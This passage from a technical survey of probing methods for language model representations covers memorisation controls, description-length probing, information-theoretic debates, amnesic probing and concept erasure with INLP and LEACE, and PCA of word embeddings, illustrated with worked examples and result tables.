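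Rosa and colleagues therefore split the training sentences at random into two halves and trained the probe on one. They then compared its test accuracy on words that occurred only in that half ("seen") with its accuracy on words that occurred only in the other half ("unseen"). Because the split was random, the words in the two groups should be equally common and equally difficult, so any gap in accuracy measures memorisation.

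They applied this to a Czech-English translation model and part-of-speech labels, averaging over ten random splits. Each cell gives accuracy on seen words, then on unseen words.

| Vectors and probe | 50 training sentences | 30,000 training sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Static embeddings, linear | 98.5 / 74.3 | 93.5 / 88.0 |
| Static embeddings, multilayer | 98.5 / 76.6 | 98.4 / 94.2 |
| Encoder output, linear | 90.5 / 87.3 | 95.8 / 95.9 |
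| Encoder output, multilayer | 97.7 / 93.3 | 97.7 / 96.1 |

The effect is large for static embeddings, up to 24 points with little training data and 4 or 5 points with the most. For the encoder's contextual output, it never exceeds 4.4 points, and it disappears for a linear probe trained on the full data. The small effect on contextual output is reassuring, given that a multilayer probe reached 92.8% on random tags. The comparison is loose because the models and languages differ, but probes that can memorise a lot seem to do little memorising when the vectors contain a simpler pattern.

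The method rarely tests common words, because a word that occurs in *n* training sentences has a chance of only about (1/2)ⁿ of falling entirely into one particular half. For ten sentences, that is about one in a thousand. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested less frequent words, but argue that these matter more because a network can treat "the" as a special case but has to generalise about rare words. The method also wouldn't detect a probe that memorised the word combinations Zhang and Bowman were worried about, because an unseen word can appear next to words the probe saw in training.

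### Counting the bits

Zhang and Bowman revealed differences between vectors by giving the probe less training data, and Hewitt and Liang did so by giving it fewer units. Both had to choose how much to reduce. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoided this choice by proposing a measure that includes the effort of learning.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a text, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and almost none for a probability near 1. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed for him to obtain one.

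The online code includes it indirectly. Alice sends the first few labels without any probe. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With *K* possible labels and blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

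where *i* runs from 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Take eight words, four possible labels, and blocks that end at words 2, 4 and 8. Sending all eight labels without a probe would cost 8 × 2 = 16 bits. Suppose that probes learn quickly from representation A and slowly from representation B:

| Words sent | A: probability of right label | A: bits | B: probability of right label | B: bits |
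|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no probe yet | 4 | no probe yet | 4 |
| 3–4 | .50 | 2 | .25 | 4 |
| 5–8 | .84 | 1 | .50 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **7** | | **12** |

Probes trained on all eight words might be equally accurate on new text. The code for A is still shorter, because its regularity was apparent after fewer examples.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which includes the probe's weights in the code length and removes units that take more bits to encode than they save. The two codes gave similar results. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units for real parts of speech, and 272 and 260 for random tags. Training thus produced the result that Hewitt and Liang had found by hand, that small probes were enough for the real task.

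Description length distinguished real tags from random ones most clearly on ELMo's static embedding layer. A multilayer probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the embeddings encode the random tags better. The description length, measured with an online code, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Accuracy ranked the random tags above the real ones in eight of ten probe designs, and description length did so in none.

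Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the embeddings had random weights. This baseline is demanding because it keeps the trained embeddings. The results are for the first contextual layer and use the online code.

| Task | Accuracy: trained / random | Kilobits: trained / random |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 |
| Constituents | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 |
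| Dependencies | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 / 106 |
| Named entities | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 35 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 / 84.4 | 212 / 365 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 |
| Relations | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.8 / 11.8 |

The claim that accuracy can't tell trained from random networks is a bit too strong. For part of speech, the code lengths differ by half while the accuracies look close, at 97.8% and 95.7%, but the lower accuracy means almost twice as many errors. For constituents, the random network's code is nearly twice as long as the trained network's, and accuracy also separates the two by nine points.

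The better argument for description length is that it's stable. When Voita and Titov changed only the probe's random seed, sometimes ELMo's first layer had the higher accuracy on part of speech and sometimes the second did. The first layer always had a clearly shorter code, at 96 kilobits against 115 in the main run. Selectivity had suggested the opposite ranking. The code for random tags was also much longer on the second layer, at 717 kilobits against 515, so both studies support the conclusion that part of speech is slightly easier to learn from the first layer and word identity is much easier. They differ on whether the ease of learning word identity should count against the first layer.

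### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel and colleagues argued that a probe can't be too strong, which contradicts the assumption behind everything so far. Probing is commonly described as finding out how much information a representation has about a feature, and they replaced "information" in that description with its mathematical definition.

The entropy H(T) of a feature *T* is the average number of bits needed to say which value it has. H(T | R) is the average number still needed by someone who knows the representation *R*. The mutual information is the difference:

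I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, because that would require the true probability of each label given each vector. A probe provides an estimate. Its average cost in bits per label, H_q(T | R), can't be lower than the true value, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the feature, and the probe that predicts best gives the tightest bound. If the researcher wants to estimate mutual information, restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. On this view, a probe that finds the feature is no different from one that "just learned the task".

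A separate step leads somewhere less comfortable. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no calculation performed on a sentence *S* can add information about *T*. BERT's vectors are the result of such a calculation, so they can't have more information about syntax than the sentence does. They can't have less either, provided that different sentences always get different vectors, because the sentence could then in principle be recovered from them. Hence

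I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

The proof by Pimentel and colleagues holds regardless of whether or how BERT was trained. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for a random network that keeps sentences distinct, so that result would be a fact about English rather than about BERT. The researchers draw this conclusion and call the search for syntax in contextual embeddings "nonsensical" under their definition.

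Real probes are imperfect, as the experiments in "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" show. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static embeddings, in eleven languages, using the best of 50 multilayer probes for each estimate. In English, part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits unexplained and fastText's left 0.39. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than fastText or slightly worse, which is impossible for the true quantities and must come from probes that had too little data. For dependency labels, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but by at most 12% of the entropy.

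Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same mathematics to defend Hewitt and Liang. A probe's average cost per label breaks down as

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL is the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The cost can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned the task well and made the gap small. The original worry was therefore a real one.

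Zhu and Rudzicz also claimed that control tasks are equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' baseline, which replaces each contextual vector with one that depends on the word alone. Their derivation supports this if the randomisation is perfect and the probes fit equally well. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz said the criteria "highly agree" because accuracy and loss in bits correlated just as weakly with each other, and Belinkov's review repeats the claim of agreement. It seems more natural to conclude that none of these criteria can substitute for another.

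### Ease of extraction

The usual reply is that probing should measure how easily a feature can be extracted, not whether the information is present in principle. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can use only the original. A network's later layers are similarly limited, because they can perform only so much computation on the vectors they receive.

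Pimentel and colleagues raise this reply themselves and recommend that future work pursue it. They objected that nobody had properly defined "easily" and that counting a probe's layers was not an adequate measure. Researchers have since proposed several definitions. Xu and colleagues' V-information, also from 2020, allows only probes from a chosen family *V*, such as linear ones, and replaces H(T | R) with the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the family achieves. Under this restriction, processing a sentence can increase the usable information.

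Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limited the data instead of the probe. Their measure starts at zero with no labelled examples and, for a flexible enough probe, approaches the ordinary mutual information as examples accumulate. In between, it can be negative. With very few English examples of dependency links, a probe predicted the labels worse from the vectors of BERT and its relatives than it would have by ignoring them, because it overfitted their many dimensions. With more data, the vectors became useful. The 2020 theorem therefore describes the end of the learning curve, and representations differ in how fast the curve rises. The online code measures something close to this, although Pimentel and Cotterell object that description length grows without limit as the dataset grows. Raw lengths therefore can't be compared across datasets,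 but they can still be used to compare two representations on the same dataset.

Preferring the simplest probe doesn't work either. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) showed that if simplicity is the only criterion, one-hot vectors beat BERT, because a very simple probe can use little beyond the identity of the word. They recommend plotting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity and comparing whole curves. But for part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot vectors and fastText beat BERT along the entire curve, with complexity measured by the size of a linear probe's weights.

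They think the task is the problem. Looking each word up in a dictionary built from the training data gets 86% of English parts of speech right, so context can add little. Having probes predict the full dependency tree, a harder task, separated the representations more than refining the score had. In English, the area under the curve was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, and BERT led in every language except Marathi, for which there was very little data.

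Zhou and Srikumar (2021) tried to avoid training a classifier in *DIRECTPROBE*, having found that one classifier's accuracy could vary by about 8% between training runs. Their method puts each labelled vector in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the nearest clusters that share a label, unless the merged cluster would overlap one with a different label. If 17 parts of speech end up as 17 clusters, flat boundaries can separate them. This happened for ELMo and both sizes of BERT, but the large version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, ended with 1,487 clusters. A linear classifier still labelled 99.97% of its training words correctly, so the parts of speech may be easier to separate than the cluster count suggests.

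The dispute is partly settled, since both sides accept the theorem and its proponents turned to ease of extraction. The two sides have not agreed on how to measure ease, and each measure depends on a choice of probe family, amount of data or penalty for complexity. Mutual information is still used as a target, though it is hard to estimate for high-dimensional vectors, as *Bird's Eye* (2021) acknowledges. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) selects the probe with the highest estimated mutual information, but notes a mismatch between this criterion and its real aim of finding where in the vector a feature is located.

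Recent studies of large models don't share a single standard either. For much of their comparison of 25 models, Li and Subramani relied on linear probes, which show what is easy to extract. Diego-Simón and colleagues compared their structural probes with the raw vectors, and Shen and colleagues reversed the probe to separate syntax from word identity. For the narrower question of whether the *model learned* a feature, comparison with an untrained network is still the most direct test, because only the training differs. It is most convincing when the probe is trained on few labelled examples and the task can't be solved from word identity.

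## Does the model use what a probe finds?

A model may not use a feature even when training has put it into the model's vectors. If a probe can decode tense from a layer, the layer's vectors contain information about tense, but the model relies on that information only if removing it would change the model's output. A probe's accuracy is direct evidence only that the information is present, though researchers have often treated it as evidence that the model uses it.

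### Training on tasks that don't need the feature

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data in which a particular feature could not help with the task. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, a standard dataset, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model tell an implication from a contradiction. They made two similar sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects, and trained comparison models on equally large samples of the full dataset.

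They then froze the models and probed their sentence vectors for the feature, using new sentences in which it did vary. None of the words that carried the feature in the probe's test sentences appeared in its training sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising verbs or nouns. These are the accuracies for a recurrent encoder that averages its vectors over the sentence, where guessing would score 50%.

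| Feature | Ordinary training data | Feature held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across the four encoders, holding the feature constant never cost the probe more than 2.6 points.

Much of the information came from the pretrained GloVe embeddings that the encoders started from. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same encoder from random embeddings and trained it on all of MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. Holding tense constant also made almost no difference with random embeddings (63.1% against 63.8%).

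The filtering relied on an automatic parser whose tense labels agreed with those of the original probing dataset only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably slipped through. A second experiment avoids this problem by replacing the sentences with strings of the letters *a* and *b*, where one string implied another if both began with the same letter. Half of the strings also had a *c* inserted at a random place. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. A network with more units than its task requires is under little pressure to discard irrelevant information. When the encoder had fewer units, the probe did worse, although the encoder's accuracy on its own task stayed the same.

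This design doesn't carry over easily to language models. Almost any feature might help predict some word, and a corpus written entirely in the past tense would be an unusual training set. Researchers instead remove the feature after training and check whether the predictions get worse.

### Removing a feature by projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) designed a removal method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), mainly to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. They train a linear classifier to predict the feature, then project every vector onto the classifier's null space, the directions that don't affect its scores. They repeat both steps on the projected vectors until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

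For a feature with two values, the classifier picks out one direction, *w*. If *w* has length 1, the projection is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Take w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then w·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and

h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

Now w·h′ = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The product is zero for every projected vector, so the classifier gives them all the same output. Removing a principal component uses the same arithmetic, but the direction comes from the variance of the data rather than from a probe.

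One round is rarely enough, because many directions in a large space can each partly predict the feature. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe vectors for words that leaned strongly male or female. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A probe with one hidden layer still got 85.0%, so the method had removed the information a linear classifier could use but left plenty of non-linear information.

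### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this projection to test whether BERT needs linguistic features to predict words. They removed a feature from the vectors in BERT's last layer and passed the edited vectors to the step that chooses a word. If that step relied on the feature, its accuracy should fall.

Any large edit might lower accuracy, so the experiment included two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other supplied the correct label as extra numbers and retrained the final step, to test whether the missing feature accounted for the drop in accuracy.

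The last three columns give word-prediction accuracy. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94%.

| Feature | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Feature removed | Random directions removed | Label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
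| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, give the clearest positive result. Removing the directions that encode them lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than five. The evidence is much weaker for dependency labels, such as subject and object, because the test removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. Removing that many ruins the predictions whichever directions are chosen, even if some of them overlap.

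Phrase boundaries show the opposite pattern. A probe found them with accuracy well above chance, yet removing them from the last layer did no harm. But when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, they saw some damage around layers 5 to 7. The model may use phrase boundaries in those layers but not in the last one.

Elazar and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.085 between probe accuracy and a feature's importance to the task, and concluded that the two are not correlated. This number is less informative than it looks because it comes from only six features, whose raw accuracies aren't comparable. For named entities, always guessing the most common label already scores 86.1%, so the probe's 93.5% is a small gain. Subtracting the share of the most common label from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation with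 the damage from removing each feature to 0.77. Ranking the features by damage also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. Phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation that a feature can be decodable but unused.

BERT's mistakes are more informative than the drop in its score, because they are the kind a model would make if it had lost information about parts of speech. With the target word hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it.

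The results also varied across layers differently from those of ordinary probes. When BERT could see the word, removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced performance most at layer 11, by 41 points, although probes could read this information with over 80% accuracy in every layer. So the layer where a feature is easiest to read is not necessarily the layer where removing it has the largest effect.

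### What else does the projection remove?

A probe may use any information that helps it predict the label, including information about other features. Projecting out the directions the probe uses then removes that information too. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that this can make a model appear to use a feature that it does not use.

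The vectors from the worked example illustrate the problem. Suppose a classifier judges whether a review is positive from the sign of the first coordinate alone, and the second coordinate encodes tense. An ideal tense probe would use the direction (0, 1). But if most past-tense reviews in the data are positive, the probe may learn (0.6, 0.8) instead. The projection then turns the first coordinate into

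0.64h₁ − 0.48h₂

A review at (1, 2) moves from 1 to −0.32 on this coordinate, so the classifier's prediction flips from positive to negative. The classifier's accuracy falls even though it never used tense.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can learn a slanted direction like this even when the feature's own coordinates would be enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof assumes a probe that maximises the gap between the two classes, and a correlation among the examples closest to its boundary. They also tested trained networks that don't meet all the proof's assumptions. In one test, they trained a model to detect contradictions, using data in which the presence of negation words like "never" did not vary so that the model would not rely on them, and then used INLP to remove negation. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, repeated projection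 eventually reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

Removing random directions can't rule this out, because directions entangled with the task will matter more than random ones. Giving the label back is a better check. For dependency labels, this restored accuracy to only 73.8%, so the projection must have destroyed other information as well. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, higher than before the removal. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the correct label is extra information that the retrained final step can use to make up for other losses.

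An experiment can also wrongly suggest that a model didn't need a feature, if non-linear traces of the feature survive and the model goes on using them. This is a particular problem in earlier layers, which have non-linear layers above them. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

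### Erasure without a trained probe

Some of the extra damage comes from the number of rounds INLP needs. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) replaces the rounds with a formula. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean vector. Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for a class depends only on that class's mean, so classes with equal means get equal average scores.

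Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by average squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here *μ* is the mean of all the vectors, and *W* whitens them, so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* picks out the directions that covary with the labels, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts only the part of *h* that lies along those directions. With 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

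LEACE's guarantee covers only linear information. Suppose nouns lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and verbs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. But multiplying the two coordinates still gives 1 for every noun and −1 for every verb. The guarantee also applies to a classifier's average loss, not to every measure of success, so a straight line can still put three of these four points on the correct side. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about measures that rank pairs of examples.

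LEACE doesn't fully resolve the problem Kumar and colleagues raised either. If past-tense reviews are mostly positive, the average past-tense vector will differ from the average present-tense vector in sentiment as well as tense, so making the averages equal necessarily removes some of the difference in sentiment. LEACE keeps the edit small, but it can't fully separate tense from sentiment when the two are correlated in the data. A later variant, SPLINCE, is meant to limit this loss by preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task's own labels.

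### Did the first results stand?

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three of the six features. Besides INLP and LEACE, it tested mean projection, which removes one direction per label, the difference between the mean representation for that label and the mean for all the others. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had reported that one such projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

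Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the feature, then after removing the same number of random directions. BERT again started at 94.1%.

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

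With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing dependency labels or fine parts of speech. This reverses the 2020 result for both features. In 2020, removing fine parts of speech had done 44 points more damage than removing random directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in how INLP trains its classifiers, which determines how many rounds it needs.

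Both newer methods give better evidence for the original conclusion that BERT uses these features. Removing the feature reduced accuracy more than removing random directions in all three cases, and restoring the label raised accuracy to almost 97%. However, the estimates of how much each feature matters changed considerably. The loss from removing dependency labels fell from 87 points to between 7 and 15, and the loss from removing coarse parts of speech fell from 32 points to between 4 and 7. Removing fine parts of speech now causes the largest loss, at 23 to 29 points.

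Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not get the data for named entities or phrase boundaries, so they did not retest the clearest example of a decodable feature that BERT didn't seem to need. Their reported results come from single runs, though repeating some of them gave similar results.

Belrose and colleagues had already found a similar pattern across layers. Erasing part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time had little effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, the same layer as in the original study. When they used INLP instead, the effect was largest at layer 6.

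They also erased parts of speech from every layer of larger, decoder-only models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions made no difference. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 bits for a predictor based only on token frequencies. A model without parts of speech should still be able to use other context, such as the topic of the text, so some of Pythia's loss probably came from feeding its layers vectors unlike those they had received in training. An older erasure method raised LLaMA's loss to 3.24, so the apparent importance of a feature still depends heavily on the method used to erase it.

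*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that, with all the leading methods it compared, changing the target feature more completely also disturbed other features more. Methods that switched a feature to a different value were more reliable than methods that removed it. Removal can also give mixed results within a single study. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) applied null-space projection, a removal method, to a model that reads about objects going into and out of boxes. When an object had gone into a box, erasing the signal at a few early layers made the model omit that object but still list the others. When an object had come out of a box, interventions at the box's label failed, even when they reversed the signal instead of erasing it.

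### When does a vector represent a feature?

Philosophers of cognitive science use the word "representation" more strictly than machine-learning researchers do, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned their usage into three criteria, each with a test:

- **Information.** The vectors carry information about the feature. A probe can predict it from them.
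- **Use.** The model uses that information for its task. Its output gets worse after an intervention that makes plausible probes less certain about this feature and leaves probes for other features unaffected.
- **Misrepresentation.** The vectors can be wrong about the feature. When they are, correcting them improves the output.

A probe is "plausible" if it could stand in for the rest of the network. If only a linear step follows the probed layer, the probe should be linear too, so a linear erasure method suits the last layer better than an early one. No existing method leaves all other features unchanged. Harding accepts that experiments can only approximate these tests and that representation comes in degrees.

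| Experiment | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichander and colleagues, tense held constant | Met | Tense could not help with the training task | Not tested |
| Elazar and colleagues, phrase boundaries in the last layer | Met | Not met | Not tested |
| Elazar and colleagues, coarse part of speech | Met | Partly met, with other information also lost | Not tested |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, parts of speech and dependency labels | Met | Met more convincingly | Not tested |

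Kumar and colleagues' experiments show that a removal test can suggest that a model uses a feature when it doesn't. They don't establish that any feature meets the use criterion. Belrose and colleagues' results on LLaMA support the claim that the model uses part-of-speech information, though removing that information may also have damaged other information.

Harding gives an example of a test for misrepresentation. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher would edit the vector so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing anything else. If the explanation is right, BERT will then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. Giulianelli and colleagues did something similar in 2018, when they used probes to improve how a recurrent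 language model tracked agreement.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a model's successes and failures. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. The amnesic results support the concern about generality, since whether phrase boundaries pass the test for use depends on the layer, even for one model and one task.

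## What does principal component analysis reveal about a model's task?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a model's vectors differ most, without starting from a chosen feature as the removal experiments did. Comparing these directions across models can show whether word vectors are spread out differently in a translation model than in a model that classifies film reviews.

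### The procedure

Suppose a model has learned two-coordinate embeddings for three words. The second column of the table gives these embeddings, which are made up for this example, and the steps below produce the other two columns.

| Word | Embedding | After centring | Scores on the two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | (5, 5) | (4, 2) | (4.2, −1.4) |
| stupid | (−1, −1) | (−2, −4) | (−4.2, −1.4) |
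| mediocre | (−1, 5) | (−2, 2) | (0, 2.8) |

The first step is to subtract the mean vector, *μ*, which is (1, 3) here. This centres the cloud of words on the origin, leaving only the differences between the words.

The second step is to compute the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) XᵀX

where the rows of *X* are the centred vectors and *n* is the number of words. The diagonal of *C* holds the variance of each coordinate. For the first coordinate this is (16 + 4 + 4)/3 = 8, and the second coordinate has the same variance. The other entries measure how far two coordinates rise and fall together, which in this case is (8 + 8 − 4)/3 = 4. Some programs divide by n − 1 instead of *n*, but this changes neither the axes nor their shares of the variance.

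The third step is to find the eigenvectors of *C*. These are the directions that *C* stretches or shrinks without turning:

Cv = λv

The factor *λ* is the eigenvalue. Multiplying *C* by (1, 1) gives (12, 12), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 12. Multiplying *C* by (−1, 1) gives (−4, 4), so the other eigenvalue is 4. The variance of the words along any direction *v* of length 1 is vᵀCv, which equals *λ* for an eigenvector. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the most variance of any direction, so it is the first principal component. The second component has the most variance of all the directions at right angles to the first, and so on.

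Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of the eigenvalues gives each component's share of the variance. In the example, the shares are 12/16 = 75% and 4/16 = 25%. A word's score on a component is *v*·(x − μ), with *v* scaled to length 1. The first component runs from "stupid" to "brilliant", and the second separates "mediocre" from the two stronger words, although the calculation used no information about sentiment. Because −*v* is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, the first component could equally have run from "brilliant" to "stupid".

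### How an axis gets a meaning

One way to interpret a component is to correlate words' scores on it with a known property of those words. Hollis and Westbury (2016), in *The principals of meaning*, did this for word2vec embeddings of 12,344 English words. They had eight measurements for each word, including its length, frequency and people's ratings of how pleasant and concrete it is. Before running PCA, they scaled every coordinate to a variance of 1, a common adjustment that stops coordinates with large values from dominating.

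In the original vectors, concreteness correlated significantly with 238 of the 300 coordinates, but never above 0.39. After PCA, it correlated significantly with only 23 components, and its correlation with the second was 0.64. Pleasantness and the sense of being in control, two of Osgood's three scales, correlated with the fifth component (0.50) and the seventh (0.38), respectively.

A second way to interpret a component is to read the words at the ends of its axis. The second component had "cynical", "pathetic" and "arrogant" at one end and "rotor", "compressor" and "duct" at the other, which fits concreteness well. Of the eight measurements, the first component correlated best with frequency (0.42), but it had "implement", "evaluate" and "finalize" at one end and "cherub", "hussy" and "senorita" at the other. Hollis and Westbury thought it might have to do with activity and power, or with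 gender. Correlations can only show which of the properties the researcher measured fits best.

Reading the words at each end of a component doesn't have this limit, but it is easy to read too much into them. The sixth component ran from "mango" and "herbs" to "throttle" and "footwork", which suggests that it reflects edibility. Hollis and Westbury accept such lists as support for an existing interpretation but not as strong grounds for a new one, because a few extreme words may not be typical of the full set of more than ten thousand. Westbury, Yang and Anderson (2024), in *The principal components of meaning, revisited*, later turned such impressions into measurements and tested them on embeddings from other collections of text. Several of these measurements, including whether a word named a person or place, predicted words' scores on the early components.

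For a category such as "verb", researchers can give each word a 1 if it belongs to the category and a 0 if it doesn't. The correlation with a component is then

r = ((m₁ − m₀)/s) √(p(1 − p))

where *m₁* is the mean score of the verbs, *m₀* the mean score of the other words, *s* the standard deviation of all the scores and *p* the proportion of words that are verbs. Suppose verbs score 1.5 standard deviations higher than other words on average. If a fifth of the words are verbs, the correlation is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. For a category that contains only 1% of the words, the same gap gives a correlation of about 0.15. A low correlation for a small category, such as prepositions, is therefore weak evidence that the component has nothing to do with it.

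A histogram of each category's scores along the component can show details that a single correlation would hide, such as a category splitting into two groups.

### Part of speech in Czech embeddings

Musil (2019), in *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA*, used correlations, histograms and word lists to compare models trained for different tasks. The static embeddings came from three translation architectures: a recurrent network, a recurrent network with attention, and a transformer. Musil trained each architecture in both directions between Czech and English, so the Czech embeddings came from the encoder when translating from Czech and from the decoder when translating into Czech. Musil also trained a word2vec model on the Czech side of the same collection of translated fiction, so differences between word2vec and the translation models can't come from differences in the Czech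 text. All the embeddings had 512 dimensions.

Musil first trained a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units to predict part of speech, using 21,882 Czech word forms that a dictionary lists under only one part of speech. Musil divided the word forms into ten groups and tested the probe on each group after training it on the other nine. The margins in the table are twice the standard deviation over the ten tests.

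| Source of the embeddings | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network, encoder | 94.7 ± 0.9 |
| Recurrent network, decoder | 97.8 ± 1.2 |
| Recurrent network with attention, encoder | 96.2 ± 1.4 |
| Recurrent network with attention, decoder | 96.1 ± 1.3 |
| Transformer, encoder | 96.4 ± 1.5 |
| Transformer, decoder | 93.4 ± 3.9 |
| word2vec | 95.0 ± 1.9 |

Judging from these scores alone, part of speech seems to matter about equally to every model. The clearest difference is between the encoder and decoder of the plain recurrent network. Musil suggests that the decoder needs more information about part of speech because it has to write grammatical Czech, while the encoder needs it only where it helps determine a word's meaning. The difference is reversed in the transformer, but its decoder's results varied so much that this could be due to chance.

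The principal components differed much more than the probe scores. Musil reports them for word2vec and only one of the three translation architectures, the plain recurrent network, on the grounds that its embeddings store more information about part of speech than those of the networks with attention. This is true of its decoder, but its encoder had the lowest probe score of the three encoders.

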